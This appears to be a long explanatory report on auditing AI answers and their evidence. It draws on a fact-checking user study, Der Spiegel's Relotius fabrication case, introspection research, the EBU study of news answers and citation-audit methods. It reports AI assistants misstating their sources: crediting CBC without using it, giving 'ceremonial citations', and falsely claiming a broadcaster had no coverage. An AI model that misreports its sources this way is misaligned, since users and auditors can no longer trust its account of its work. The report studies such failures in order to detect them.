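Ratings and interviews record what people think of explanations, whereas *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 208 members of the public did with them. Each participant saw eight real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. A language model had labelled each claim true or false, and was right about four. Alongside each claim, participants saw the model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two short evidence documents they could click to open. They had five minutes per claim to use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

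The researchers divided participants into three groups. One read an explanation of why the evidence justified the verdict. The second read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which a method called CLUE had drafted from agreements and conflicts in the evidence. The third group's "explanation" only repeated the verdict and percentage.

The researchers first tried the task on five people, who read the evidence, made up their own minds about the claim and largely ignored the AI. The researchers therefore stopped asking whether the claim was true and asked whether to use the AI's verdict. They also added the time limit. Both changes pushed people towards the AI's output, but 64% of participants in the main experiment still opened both documents for every claim. Only three people opened none.

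Fewer people opened all the evidence when they had a real explanation to read. In the group without one, 83% did, compared with 57% of those who read verdict explanations and 55% of those who read uncertainty explanations. Some people evidently felt that the explanation had told them enough.

The drop didn't lead to a clear increase in mistakes. Across all groups, participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The rate for wrong verdicts was 32% with uncertainty explanations, 39% with verdict explanations and 36% with neither. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of explanation type on reliance, but they had recruited only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a smaller one.

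Participants were only somewhat better than chance at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They accepted right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Since half of the verdicts were right, a verdict that a participant accepted had roughly a 67% chance of being correct. That would be a poor result for an auditor, even allowing for the time limit and the participants' lack of training.

An explanation can mislead even when its quotations are accurate. One of the claims was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, and the model classified it as true with 73% certainty. The explanation quoted a statement from the first document that most brands sell mesh bags made partly of plastic. The sentence just before it contains the words "but not all tea bags," so a reader who checked only the quotation would find it accurate and could miss that the verdict was wrong.

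The uncertainty explanation for the same claim was more helpful. It gave three reasons, all against the model's verdict, so an attentive reader might have wondered why the model was still 73% certain.

The percentages were also easy to misread. For two other claims, the model's certainty in its verdict was 31% and 29%. These figures can't be the probabilities the model gave its verdicts, because according to the appendix it chose among three labels (true, false and not enough information), and the likeliest of three options must have a probability of at least a third. The researchers derived the figures from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability is spread over the labels. But the instructions described the score as how confident the system was of being correct, and many participants would naturally have read 31% as a 31% chance that the verdict was correct.

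Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI's output. The experiment can't establish this, because all three groups had the evidence. A fourth group with explanations but no evidence would have shown how many more wrong verdicts people accept when they can't check it. The experiment does show that most people will open evidence when it is close at hand and their task is to judge an answer.

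Participants' own reports partly agree with this. They said they used the evidence in 68% of decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. Those who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). Participants were asked about trust only at the end, so trust may have kept them from checking, or checking may have lowered their trust. Click logs also can't show whether participants read the documents they opened.

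Eight claims is also a small sample, so a single confusing claim makes up an eighth of the results and a quarter of the results for wrong verdicts. Different claims or longer documents might have changed the figures considerably.

### The missing source names

The researchers also removed the names of the sources, so that participants' opinions of a publisher wouldn't affect the results, and told everyone to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. This was sensible for the experiment, but it removed information people rely on heavily. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) asked 406 crowdworkers and journalists how they judge whether a news article is reliable. About 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation or credibility, and details about the source were also the most requested additional information.

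Without source names, participants in the Copenhagen experiment looked for substitutes. Some tried to guess the source from the format or language, and some trusted documents that contained statistics. An unreliable document can easily include numbers, so trusting documents for their statistics is a bad habit for an AI system to encourage.

The text of the two documents for the tea bag claim shows that both come from companies that advertise their own tea bags as free of plastic. Under the codes' interests test, a fact-checker would have to tell readers that these companies profit from worry about plastic in other brands. Participants, however, were told to assume that the evidence was reliable. If an evidence trace gives a passage without its publisher, readers can check whether the passage supports the claim, but not whether the publisher has an interest in it.

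### How often people open sources

In ordinary use, people open sources much less often. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants clicked links in AI answers 7% to 28% of the time. The rate was lowest for health questions, where a mistake could matter most. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found click and hover rates below 25% on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with about 12% for clicks, and users were still satisfied with the answers.

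The lowest figure comes from people's own browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used data from a panel of internet users to study pages where Google displayed an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. The study counted only the first three cited links, so the true rate may be a little higher. Many of the searches were probably also for things people wouldn't bother to check.

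Convenience probably explains only part of the difference between 1% and 64%. In the Copenhagen experiment the documents opened on the same screen, whereas a link takes the reader to another site and a page of unknown length. But the participants also had reasons to check that someone looking up a recipe doesn't have: they were being paid to evaluate an AI system, had only two short documents per claim, and knew that the verdict might be wrong.

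Making sources easier to see doesn't always produce more clicks. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) tested several ways of displaying sources with 394 people. A list that users had to expand drew the most clicks, an average of 0.85 per person. Cards that showed a source's details on hover drew the fewest, at 0.32. The cards may have satisfied people's curiosity, so fewer clicks need not mean less checking. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), an experiment in which 372 people wrote essays with an AI assistant, found that those who deliberately expanded a source went on to read more often. The extra step may have made them commit to reading, or they may have been planning to read anyway.

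Low click rates on sources are less of a problem for a published fact-check than for a chatbot's answer. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of opening the sources, independently of the others. If 100 people read the same article, the chance that at least one will open them is 63%. That reader can report a mistake to the organisation, which then has to correct it for everyone. A chatbot may write an answer for only one person, so if that person doesn't open the sources, nobody does, and finding a mistake in one conversation doesn't correct it in others. AI answers may therefore need an auditor whose job is to check the sources.

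## Der Spiegel's invented reports and the checks behind a newsroom's word

The German news magazine Der Spiegel has a checking department of about 80 staff, around 50 of whom verify texts before publication. No other German publication has one nearly as large. Claas Relotius, a prize-winning reporter, still got invented material past it for years, until the magazine disclosed the fraud in December 2018. In Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), a three-person commission reconstructed how he did it. Two of its members worked for the magazine, and Relotius declined to speak to them, so the account comes from the newsroom's side.

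### How the stories got through

Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for Der Spiegel and its website. The best known were long narrative reports, often set in places few German readers would visit. The magazine's checkers normally work by subject, but the society department, where Relotius worked, had its own checker, who had verified its stories since 2001 with little help, wherever they were set. The checker rarely consulted the subject specialists, and colleagues noticed that he made unusually few corrections. The guidelines also allowed lighter checking for descriptions of places and social settings.

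Relotius knew how to exploit his fact-checkers' trust. He asked for help with minor details he said he was unsure of, and told them not to bother with others because he had them from the local police. When a detail was contradictory or couldn't be verified, he said he had seen it himself or read the files on site. An English-language Der Spiegel article, quoted in the blog post *advice for der spiegel*, describes this kind of on-the-ground reporting as based on "fundamental trust" in the journalist.

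He also wrote doubt into the stories. Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, later remembered wondering why a woman of nearly 100 living in the United States had so much to say about German party politics. But the text itself mentioned doubts and lapses of memory, which sounded honest and gave him nothing to check, and he let it pass.

Some of the errors were easy to find. In November 2015 a reader found mistakes in one story with a Google search and emailed a detailed list of them. The editor's office forwarded the email, and nobody replied. The checking department concluded in January 2019 that very careful work could have uncovered the fabrications if the checkers had been sceptical of Relotius from the start. So part of the failure was ordinary carelessness, and better use of public sources would have helped.

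In another case, a Spiegel television crew went to Iraq in 2017 and found a boy from one of Relotius's reports. His name and prison were different from those in the report, and he was probably not the brother of the other boy in the story. Relotius came to the editing room and explained the discrepancies away. At his request, the film-maker changed the boy's name in the film to the one Relotius had used, supposedly to protect the child. The crew didn't pursue the matter, partly because they assumed the checkers had already verified the article.

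### How a colleague exposed him

In November 2018 Relotius and a freelance colleague, Juan Moreno, wrote a joint story about the US-Mexico border. Moreno reported on migrants in Mexico, while Relotius described an armed militia in Arizona. When Moreno saw the photographs chosen for the story, he noticed that a man Relotius called "Chris Jaeger" had appeared in the *New York Times* as Chris Maloof.

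Moreno sent his evidence to the checker. According to Moreno, the checker replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. The checker confirmed this to the commission, adding that Moreno had told him to throw the email away. Moreno then took his suspicions to Matthias Geyer, who ran the society department. Geyer's department passed Moreno's email to Relotius and asked for a written response, which gave Relotius time to invent a defence. Moreno didn't see that response for three weeks.

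He went to Arizona at his own expense. On 30 November he filmed Tim Foley, the militia's leader in the story, who said he had never met Relotius. On the same day Der Spiegel published a cover story on climate change with passages by Relotius from the Pacific island state of Kiribati, where he had never been. A few days later Maloof also denied knowing him and showed that his hands didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described.

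To counter the videos, Relotius altered an email from Foley's wife, who had written to ask how he could publish a long story about the militia without visiting it. He made her message appear to confirm a meeting and showed it to his superiors on his phone. Ullrich Fichtner, the incoming editor who was handling the case, found the email "strong" and began to doubt the videos. To show that such an email could be faked, a friend of Moreno's set up an address that differed by one digit from that of another supposed militia member, and used it to send the newsroom an absurd message vouching for Relotius.

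The matter ended within days. One of Relotius's department heads got him to talk, and the magazine then opened his work email account and found how he had altered the message. He confessed the same day. Schuler adds in *Telling it like it is* that Moreno had never met Relotius in person and thought this helped him see through Relotius.

### Agreement that proves little

Much of what the checker compared with the manuscript came from Relotius himself. A competent forger makes his material match his story, so an invented scene would pass that comparison about as often as a real one. Fichtner made a similar mistake with the email, which fitted Relotius's story perfectly but was shown to him by Relotius. The useful evidence came from sources Relotius didn't control, such as the original message in the account and the two men in Arizona.

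Evidence traces can have the same problem even when nobody intends to deceive. A language model that writes an answer and then describes how it researched that answer will tend to produce two texts that match, and an auditor who checks only whether they match is doing what Der Spiegel's checker did.

The commission's remedies mostly aim to get evidence from outside the author's control. It proposed that the magazine pick a random page each week and check the story on it more thoroughly, asking for notes, recordings, and contact details for the people in the story and any interpreter or driver. The commission expected that someone like Relotius would then know he would eventually be caught. If each article had a 2% chance of selection (an illustrative figure), a reporter with 60 articles would have a 70% chance of facing at least one check.

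The commission also wanted two sources for every relevant factual claim and specified that they must be independent of each other, a condition the fact-checkers' codes don't specify. Its general principle was that readers should be able to know that a story is true, not have to believe it.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Relotius lied about his work, but an honest reporter can also give a wrong account of their own. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether people can report their reasons simply by looking inward, as people who distrust AI explanations sometimes assume they can.

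Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people asked why they did something often infer a plausible cause instead of observing the actual one. In the best-known example, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

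A second experiment tested where such explanations come from. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect a rating.

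| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants and observers were both right about intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgments, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows people are aware of their reasons only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

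That is a good standard, and it would suit AI explanations too, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise. Critics have also faulted the statistics, and one reanalysis of the experiment found signs that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

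In another reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished what people say while doing a task from what they say afterwards. Someone thinking aloud can report whatever they are attending to at that moment. Errors arise when a researcher asks about something the person never attended to and the person has to infer the answer. The shoppers presumably paid no attention to position, so they had nothing to remember. On this view, people can report some things well and others poorly, and reports made at the time deserve more weight.

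The most direct recent test supports a more favourable view of people's ability to report what drove their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine features, such as size or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Excluding the many participants who had used only one feature, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only slightly.

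Morris and colleagues also showed outside observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, but the participants still described their own choices better. The participants therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test against observers who were better informed than those in the original study. They were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had weighed everything or relied on a shortcut.

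These results don't contradict the stockings experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked about features that were in plain view and obviously relevant, and a stocking's position on a table is neither. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes the related objection that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper might correctly recall comparing the weave of two pairs without knowing what biased the comparison. That may defend introspection, but it still leaves an auditor without a complete causal account.

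So humans, like machines, can give unfaithful explanations of their own judgments. A fact-checker can probably say which dataset settled a verdict, especially if asked the same afternoon, but she is much less likely to know whether reading one document before another affected how she judged them. Newsrooms therefore rely on evidence other than people's accounts of their own reasoning.

### What backs up a reporter's word, and whether AI has it

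The commission at Der Spiegel wanted reporters to keep, for at least two years, photographs of the people they describe, contact details, proof that they visited the places in the story, and an approved text or audio file of each interview. The closest AI equivalent is the log, which has one advantage over a reporter's notebook because the surrounding software writes it rather than the agent. That advantage is lost if the agent can edit the log, or if the auditor receives only the agent's own notes. An operator can also delete logs or never show them to the user.

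Moreno emailed his evidence to Geyer on 18 November. According to the commission, someone in charge at Der Spiegel could have exposed Relotius after that by having the accusations checked, for example by contacting Maloof on Instagram. An auditor of an AI answer can likewise reopen the cited pages and call the people they quote. Pages change and disappear, so the system needs to save a copy of what it read.

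Waiting for sources to complain is much less reliable. Bangor Daily News (2018) published a suggestion that newsrooms should routinely contact some sources after publication, because few people complain and Relotius wrote mostly about people abroad who couldn't get the magazine. A resident of one American town he wrote about tweeted a complaint to Der Spiegel, but nobody at the magazine noticed it. Someone misrepresented in a private chatbot conversation is even less likely to find out.

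A second model or a person can review an AI answer, as a second editor reviews an article. The reviewer has to open the sources, because a model that sees only the first model's summary has to trust it, just as the checker had to believe the author. Two copies of the same model may also misread a page in the same way.

Extra checks can also make people careless. One checker told the commission that some editors worked sloppily and used the checking department to make badly researched stories printable, and the commission repeatedly heard suspicions that checking made editors complacent. It therefore proposed leaving one randomly chosen article a week unchecked, so that every author would work as if nobody would check their work. Skipping review wouldn't make a model more careful, but auditing a few unreviewed answers would show how often it is wrong without review.

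Questioning the author worked badly at Der Spiegel as long as Relotius could answer with documents of his own. It works even less well with a chatbot. A model asked why it gave an answer can usually reread the conversation, but it has no memory of the earlier run beyond whatever text the system has kept, and in a new conversation it may not have even that. It composes a new explanation from the text available, rather like the observers who guessed at other people's reasons. If the developer has since replaced the model, the question goes to a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

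A newsroom cannot redo a reporter's work as if one interview had never happened, but an auditor can run a similar test on an AI model if the operator has kept the model version, the settings and the full input. The auditor removes one document, runs the model again and sees whether the answer changes. Experiments on models' stated reasons use the same approach.

Relotius lost his job, the checker left, and two of Relotius's former superiors gave up their posts. Such consequences give other journalists a reason to be careful. A model has no career to lose, so the penalty for a bad answer has to fall on the company that built or deployed it. The company can then train the model to make fewer of the mistakes that audits find. But if the audits test only whether an answer matches its explanation, training might improve the match without making the answer more accurate.

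After the scandal, Der Spiegel rechecked everything Relotius had written for it and published the results, which it could do because it knew what it had printed. If an AI company learned that a popular source was false, it would need stored answers to find those that relied on the source, and a way to reach the people who had received them. A new model version might stop repeating the error, but releasing it wouldn't alert people who had already seen the error.

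Who receives the complaint matters too. In July 2018 a reader who knew a lot about the American death penalty sent Relotius an annotated copy of one of his stories, suspecting that he had made it up. He replied the next day, thanked her warmly and talked her out of her suspicion. By her account, her objections never reached his editors. The commission recommended that someone other than the author handle such letters. A user who tells a chatbot that it has made a mistake is also complaining to the source of the mistake, and may get an apology and a new answer without anyone at the company hearing of it.

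## Journalists' assessment of AI answers to news questions

Der Spiegel's checkers judged the work of a colleague they knew and trusted, but the 271 journalists who assessed AI assistants' answers in 2025 weren't told which assistant had written each one. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised the exercise with the BBC. For the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity.

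### Questions, products and ratings

Every broadcaster asked each assistant the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The project team took them from people's real searches and favoured topics that most of the broadcasters had covered. It did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Some broadcasters added questions about local news, but the headline figures exclude these and are based on 2,709 answers.

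Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters used the free versions of the AI assistants with default settings, as most people probably do, and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The free ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and the free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

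The journalists rated each answer on accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotations), sourcing, the distinction between opinion and fact, editorialising, and context. Editorialising meant adding a slant that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. For each criterion, the journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria also defined significance by material effect. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it.

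Project teams then rechecked every issue that an assessor had rated significant. These checks were better at removing unfounded criticisms than at finding faults the assessor had missed.

The assessors were only partly blinded to which assistant had written each answer. Perplexity sometimes added lists of up to 19 links and Gemini had its own way of crediting sources, so an experienced user might have recognised either. Assessors also knew that every answer came from an AI system. The assessment included no human-written answers, so there is no way to tell how many significant issues the same journalists would have found in ordinary news copy.

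### Bad sourcing and false claims

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. About 20% had a significant problem with the accuracy of facts or quotations, which the table lists separately using the raw counts in EBU's appendix.

| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
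|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy, without quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotations, in answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising, in answers using the broadcaster's content | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |

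Gemini raises the averages considerably. Across the other three assistants, 18% of answers had a significant sourcing issue and about 34% had a significant issue of any kind. Gemini's result is partly due to a rule that counted any answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue, which applied to 42% of its answers. By subtraction, about half of the Gemini answers that did contain links also had a significant sourcing issue.

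Yet Gemini also had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. In at least 57% of its answers, the assessors found a serious sourcing problem but no serious factual error. They may have missed some errors, since unsourced claims take longer to check. The 31% should therefore not be read as a rate of false claims. One Gemini answer included no link on whether Türkiye is in the European Union, with the explanation that the fact is widely known. That is true, but a reader who doubted the claim would have had no source to check.

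An auditor would benefit from knowing how often sourcing and accuracy faults occur in the same answer, which EBU's totals don't show. If unsupported claims are false much more often than supported ones, a sourcing test also helps to detect errors. The totals do show that comparing assistants by sourcing alone would have given the wrong impression of their accuracy.

The share of answers with a significant issue varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

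The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster assessed only about 120 answers, but if the true rate were 45% everywhere, nearly all of them would still fall between roughly 36% and 54%. Differences in language, websites and the strictness of the journalists could all explain the remaining variation, and the study wasn't designed to separate them. The EBU briefed assessors with worked examples of each rating but doesn't report how often two assessors agreed about the same answer.

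### The comparison with the earlier BBC round

The BBC had run a smaller study on its own, using answers from December 2024. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. In the 2025 round, the BBC assessed 237 answers, including those to its local questions, and found significant issues in 37%. The 14-percentage-point drop is too large to attribute to chance, which could plausibly account for about eight points either way.

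The more detailed results are less certain. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. Problems with distinguishing opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%.

The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which might hide some of the improvement. But the team had to choose the questions further ahead in the second round, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst. That change would make the improvement look larger.

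The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% in the second round compared with 3% in the first, so they might now give wrong answers to hard questions they would once have declined.

### The toolkit's good answer and its faults

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) uses the journalists' comments to describe a good answer and list 38 faults. A good answer gets its facts and quotations right, includes the context a reader needs, separates opinion from fact, and makes clear where its information comes from. Its sources should contain the specific information the assistant cites them for, be easy to open, and carry a note about any relevant affiliation.

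Much of this overlaps with the fact-checkers' codes. The toolkit adds one criterion, that an answer should convey how certain each statement is, while the codes have no scale of certainty. The toolkit has no equivalent of the second-source test.

Fourteen of the 38 faults concern sourcing. The most basic is citing a source that doesn't contain the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures and cited two sources, but many of the figures appeared in neither. SRF's journalist found it nearly impossible to tell whether the figures were true. A journalist at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial citations".

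An answer can also mislead when its numbers match the source. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, so an auditor searching the page for them would have passed the answer. But the researchers had enough data to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, so the proportion was 25 out of 29, or 86%, not the 11% the answer implied. The toolkit classifies this as missing context, but the passage doesn't support the claim as a reader would understand it.

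A mismatch between an answer and its cited source occasionally gives a clue about how the assistant reached the answer. Asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April. According to the EBU, the source it cited contained the right name. If ChatGPT had relied on that page, it would probably have named Leo XIV, so the answer more likely came from the model's training. In another case, Perplexity wrote that Putin had been president for 25 years, overlooking his four years as prime minister. The Lithuanian assessor suspected that the error came from a source saying he had *ruled* for 25 years. If so, Perplexity used the source but misread it. Both explanations are guesses, since the journalists had the answers and links but no logs.

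### False statements about sourcing

An assistant can also misstate its sources in the answer itself. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini introduced its explanation as a breakdown "according to CBC News". None of its five links led to CBC, and CBC's journalists couldn't find the statements in their own coverage, apart from remarks by experts in interviews.

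Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable statements of this kind in 54% of its answers, and no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU suspects that the wording of the questions was partly responsible. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's sources, and Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster's name. If so, the rate for ordinary questions could be much lower. The result still casts doubt on assistants' accounts of their own work, because an assistant asked to use a particular source may credit that source without using it.

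An auditor can reject the CBC answer just by comparing the name in the text with the links, but would need the log to prove that Gemini never received a CBC article.

Assistants also made false statements about what they hadn't found. Perplexity told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that NRK had no coverage of the Myanmar earthquake, then offered search results that included NRK pages. When it found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

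### Secondary reports credited as original

News organisations publish many stories that they buy from agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP), either whole or with small changes. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity credited RTBF with information from articles that came almost entirely from agencies. The bylines named AFP alongside RTBF, but the answer left AFP out.

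Such an answer can pass the support test because the cited page exists and contains the claim. But the reader can't tell how many independent sources the claim has. If an answer cites two broadcasters for a death toll and both took it from the same AFP dispatch, the figure has only one source, and the second-source test in the fact-checkers' codes wouldn't detect this either.

AI assistants make a similar error when they attribute an interviewee's opinion to the broadcaster. Copilot credited an analysis by ZDFheute, the news service of the German broadcaster ZDF, with the finding that climate change had raised the risk of fires in Los Angeles. Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, had actually said this. Readers need her name to judge the finding because the evidence is hers.

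Some claims take more steps to trace. In an answer about Musk, Gemini attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde*, but the assessor could not trace it further because the article was behind a paywall.

In principle, an auditor can check this simply by reading the byline and any credits in the text, then tracing each one to whoever gathered the information. A log is little help because it would correctly show that the assistant opened the RTBF page. EBU doesn't report how often this fault occurs, so it could be rare or very common. Assessors looking for false claims may often have let it pass.

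### Over-confident tone

The toolkit lists over-confident tone under "operational issues" rather than sourcing, though the two are connected. ChatGPT's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE included the unattributed judgement that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics. When such a judgement isn't attributed to a named analyst, readers have no one to look up, and the judgement seems more certain than it is.

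Overstatement is harder to audit than a missing link because neither the toolkit nor the European code specifies when a claim is too strong. Measuring it therefore requires a standard set in advance.

The toolkit's other example shows that careful people also make attribution errors. An assistant told RTVE that Trump was not only starting a trade war but had already escalated it. The toolkit attributes this sentence to Perplexity, but the main study attributes it to ChatGPT.

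### The broadcasters' interest in the result

The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers' attention and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The parent company of two participants, CBC and Radio-Canada, is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. EBU (2025) said in its press release that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* announced a campaign, based on the study, to stop AI systems distorting news. Under the fact-checkers' interests test, a reader should know all this, and the study is fairly open about it, including the lawsuit.

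This interest matters more for some results than for others. Anyone can confirm that an answer has no links or names a dead pope as the current one. Whether Wikipedia is an appropriate source is more a matter of judgment, and a broadcaster that would prefer assistants to cite broadcasters has a reason to be strict. So does a journalist assessing an answer that attributes to her employer something it didn't say. The assessors weren't supposed to penalise an assistant for using other publishers' work, which removes the crudest form of bias. Much of the argument could be settled by having assessors with no stake rate a sample of the same answers.

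Journalists reported that assessing a single answer could take several hours, compared with five minutes per claim in the Copenhagen experiment. The time required is one reason researchers have turned to automated citation checks.

### The companies' response and newer systems

Reuters asked the four companies for comment when the study came out. Its story, which CGTN republished as *New research shows AI assistants make widespread errors about the news* (2025), contains only general statements the companies had made earlier. Google had said it welcomes feedback, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on the problem of false output. Perplexity's website advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes. The broadcasters tested its free product instead, and accuracy is a separate issue from the complaint about sources.

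The free version of ChatGPT had already moved to GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, before the study was published, while the free version of Gemini still ran on 2.5 Flash. Both models named in the study are now old.

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. It also cited a newer finding that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% in the survey's 2025 edition.

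Two tests from 2026 suggest how newer assistants behave, but both concern propaganda. NPR, the American public radio network and one of the 22 broadcasters, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They put 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) writes that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

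The other test, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), had a less encouraging result. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported in September that chatbots were passing on material from outlets under European sanctions. The two results are compatible because an assistant can reject a planted falsehood and still choose a bad source for something else.

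Neither test repeats the broadcasters' work, so the 45% and 31% figures still describe only four free products over 18 days in 2025. Results improved between the BBC's two rounds, which is a reason to expect lower figures now, at least for simple questions. But Gemini's accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% between those rounds while its sourcing hardly changed, so a newer model that makes fewer factual errors won't necessarily cite its sources better.

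## AI research reports checked against their sources and logs

The broadcasters' journalists could spend several hours checking one news answer, and research agents' reports are much longer. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 142 statements per report from the deep research mode of OpenAI's GPT-5. To check many reports, researchers have divided the work into small steps that software can do. Some researchers also compare the report with the agent's log.

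### How a citation audit works

A citation audit has four steps.

1. Split the report into claims. Most audits treat each sentence as one claim, although a sentence can contain several.
2. Pair each claim with its citations. A link that follows two sentences may belong to both or only to the last, so this step involves some guesswork.
3. Fetch the cited pages and extract their text.
4. Judge whether each page supports the claim that cites it.

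The usual test for the last step comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to the source, [statement]." In its example, a chatbot states that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. The source doesn't give his age, but the statement passes because anyone can calculate it from the source's dates for his birth (February 1943) and the album's release (November 1968). The statement would also pass if the source had his birthday wrong, since the paper leaves the quality of sources to other checks.

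Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two measures on this test:

- *citation precision* = citations that support their claim / all citations
- *citation recall* = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need support

Liu and colleagues argue that every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic." They exempt only statements such as a chatbot's remarks about itself. The table applies both measures to a made-up report on a city's buses.

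| Claim | Citations | What the cited pages contain | Supporting citations | Claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city runs 300 buses | 2 | Both give the figure | 2 | Yes |
| Fares rose in March | 1 | The page confirms it | 1 | Yes |
| Passenger numbers fell by 8% | 1 | The page discusses passengers but has no figure | 0 | No |
| The fleet includes electric and hydrogen buses | 2 | One page covers electric buses, the other hydrogen | 2 | Yes |
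| Roadworks cause most delays | 0 | | 0 | No |

Five of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 83%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. The fourth claim has two citations that each cover only half of it, but Liu and colleagues count such citations when they cover the whole claim together and neither covers it alone.

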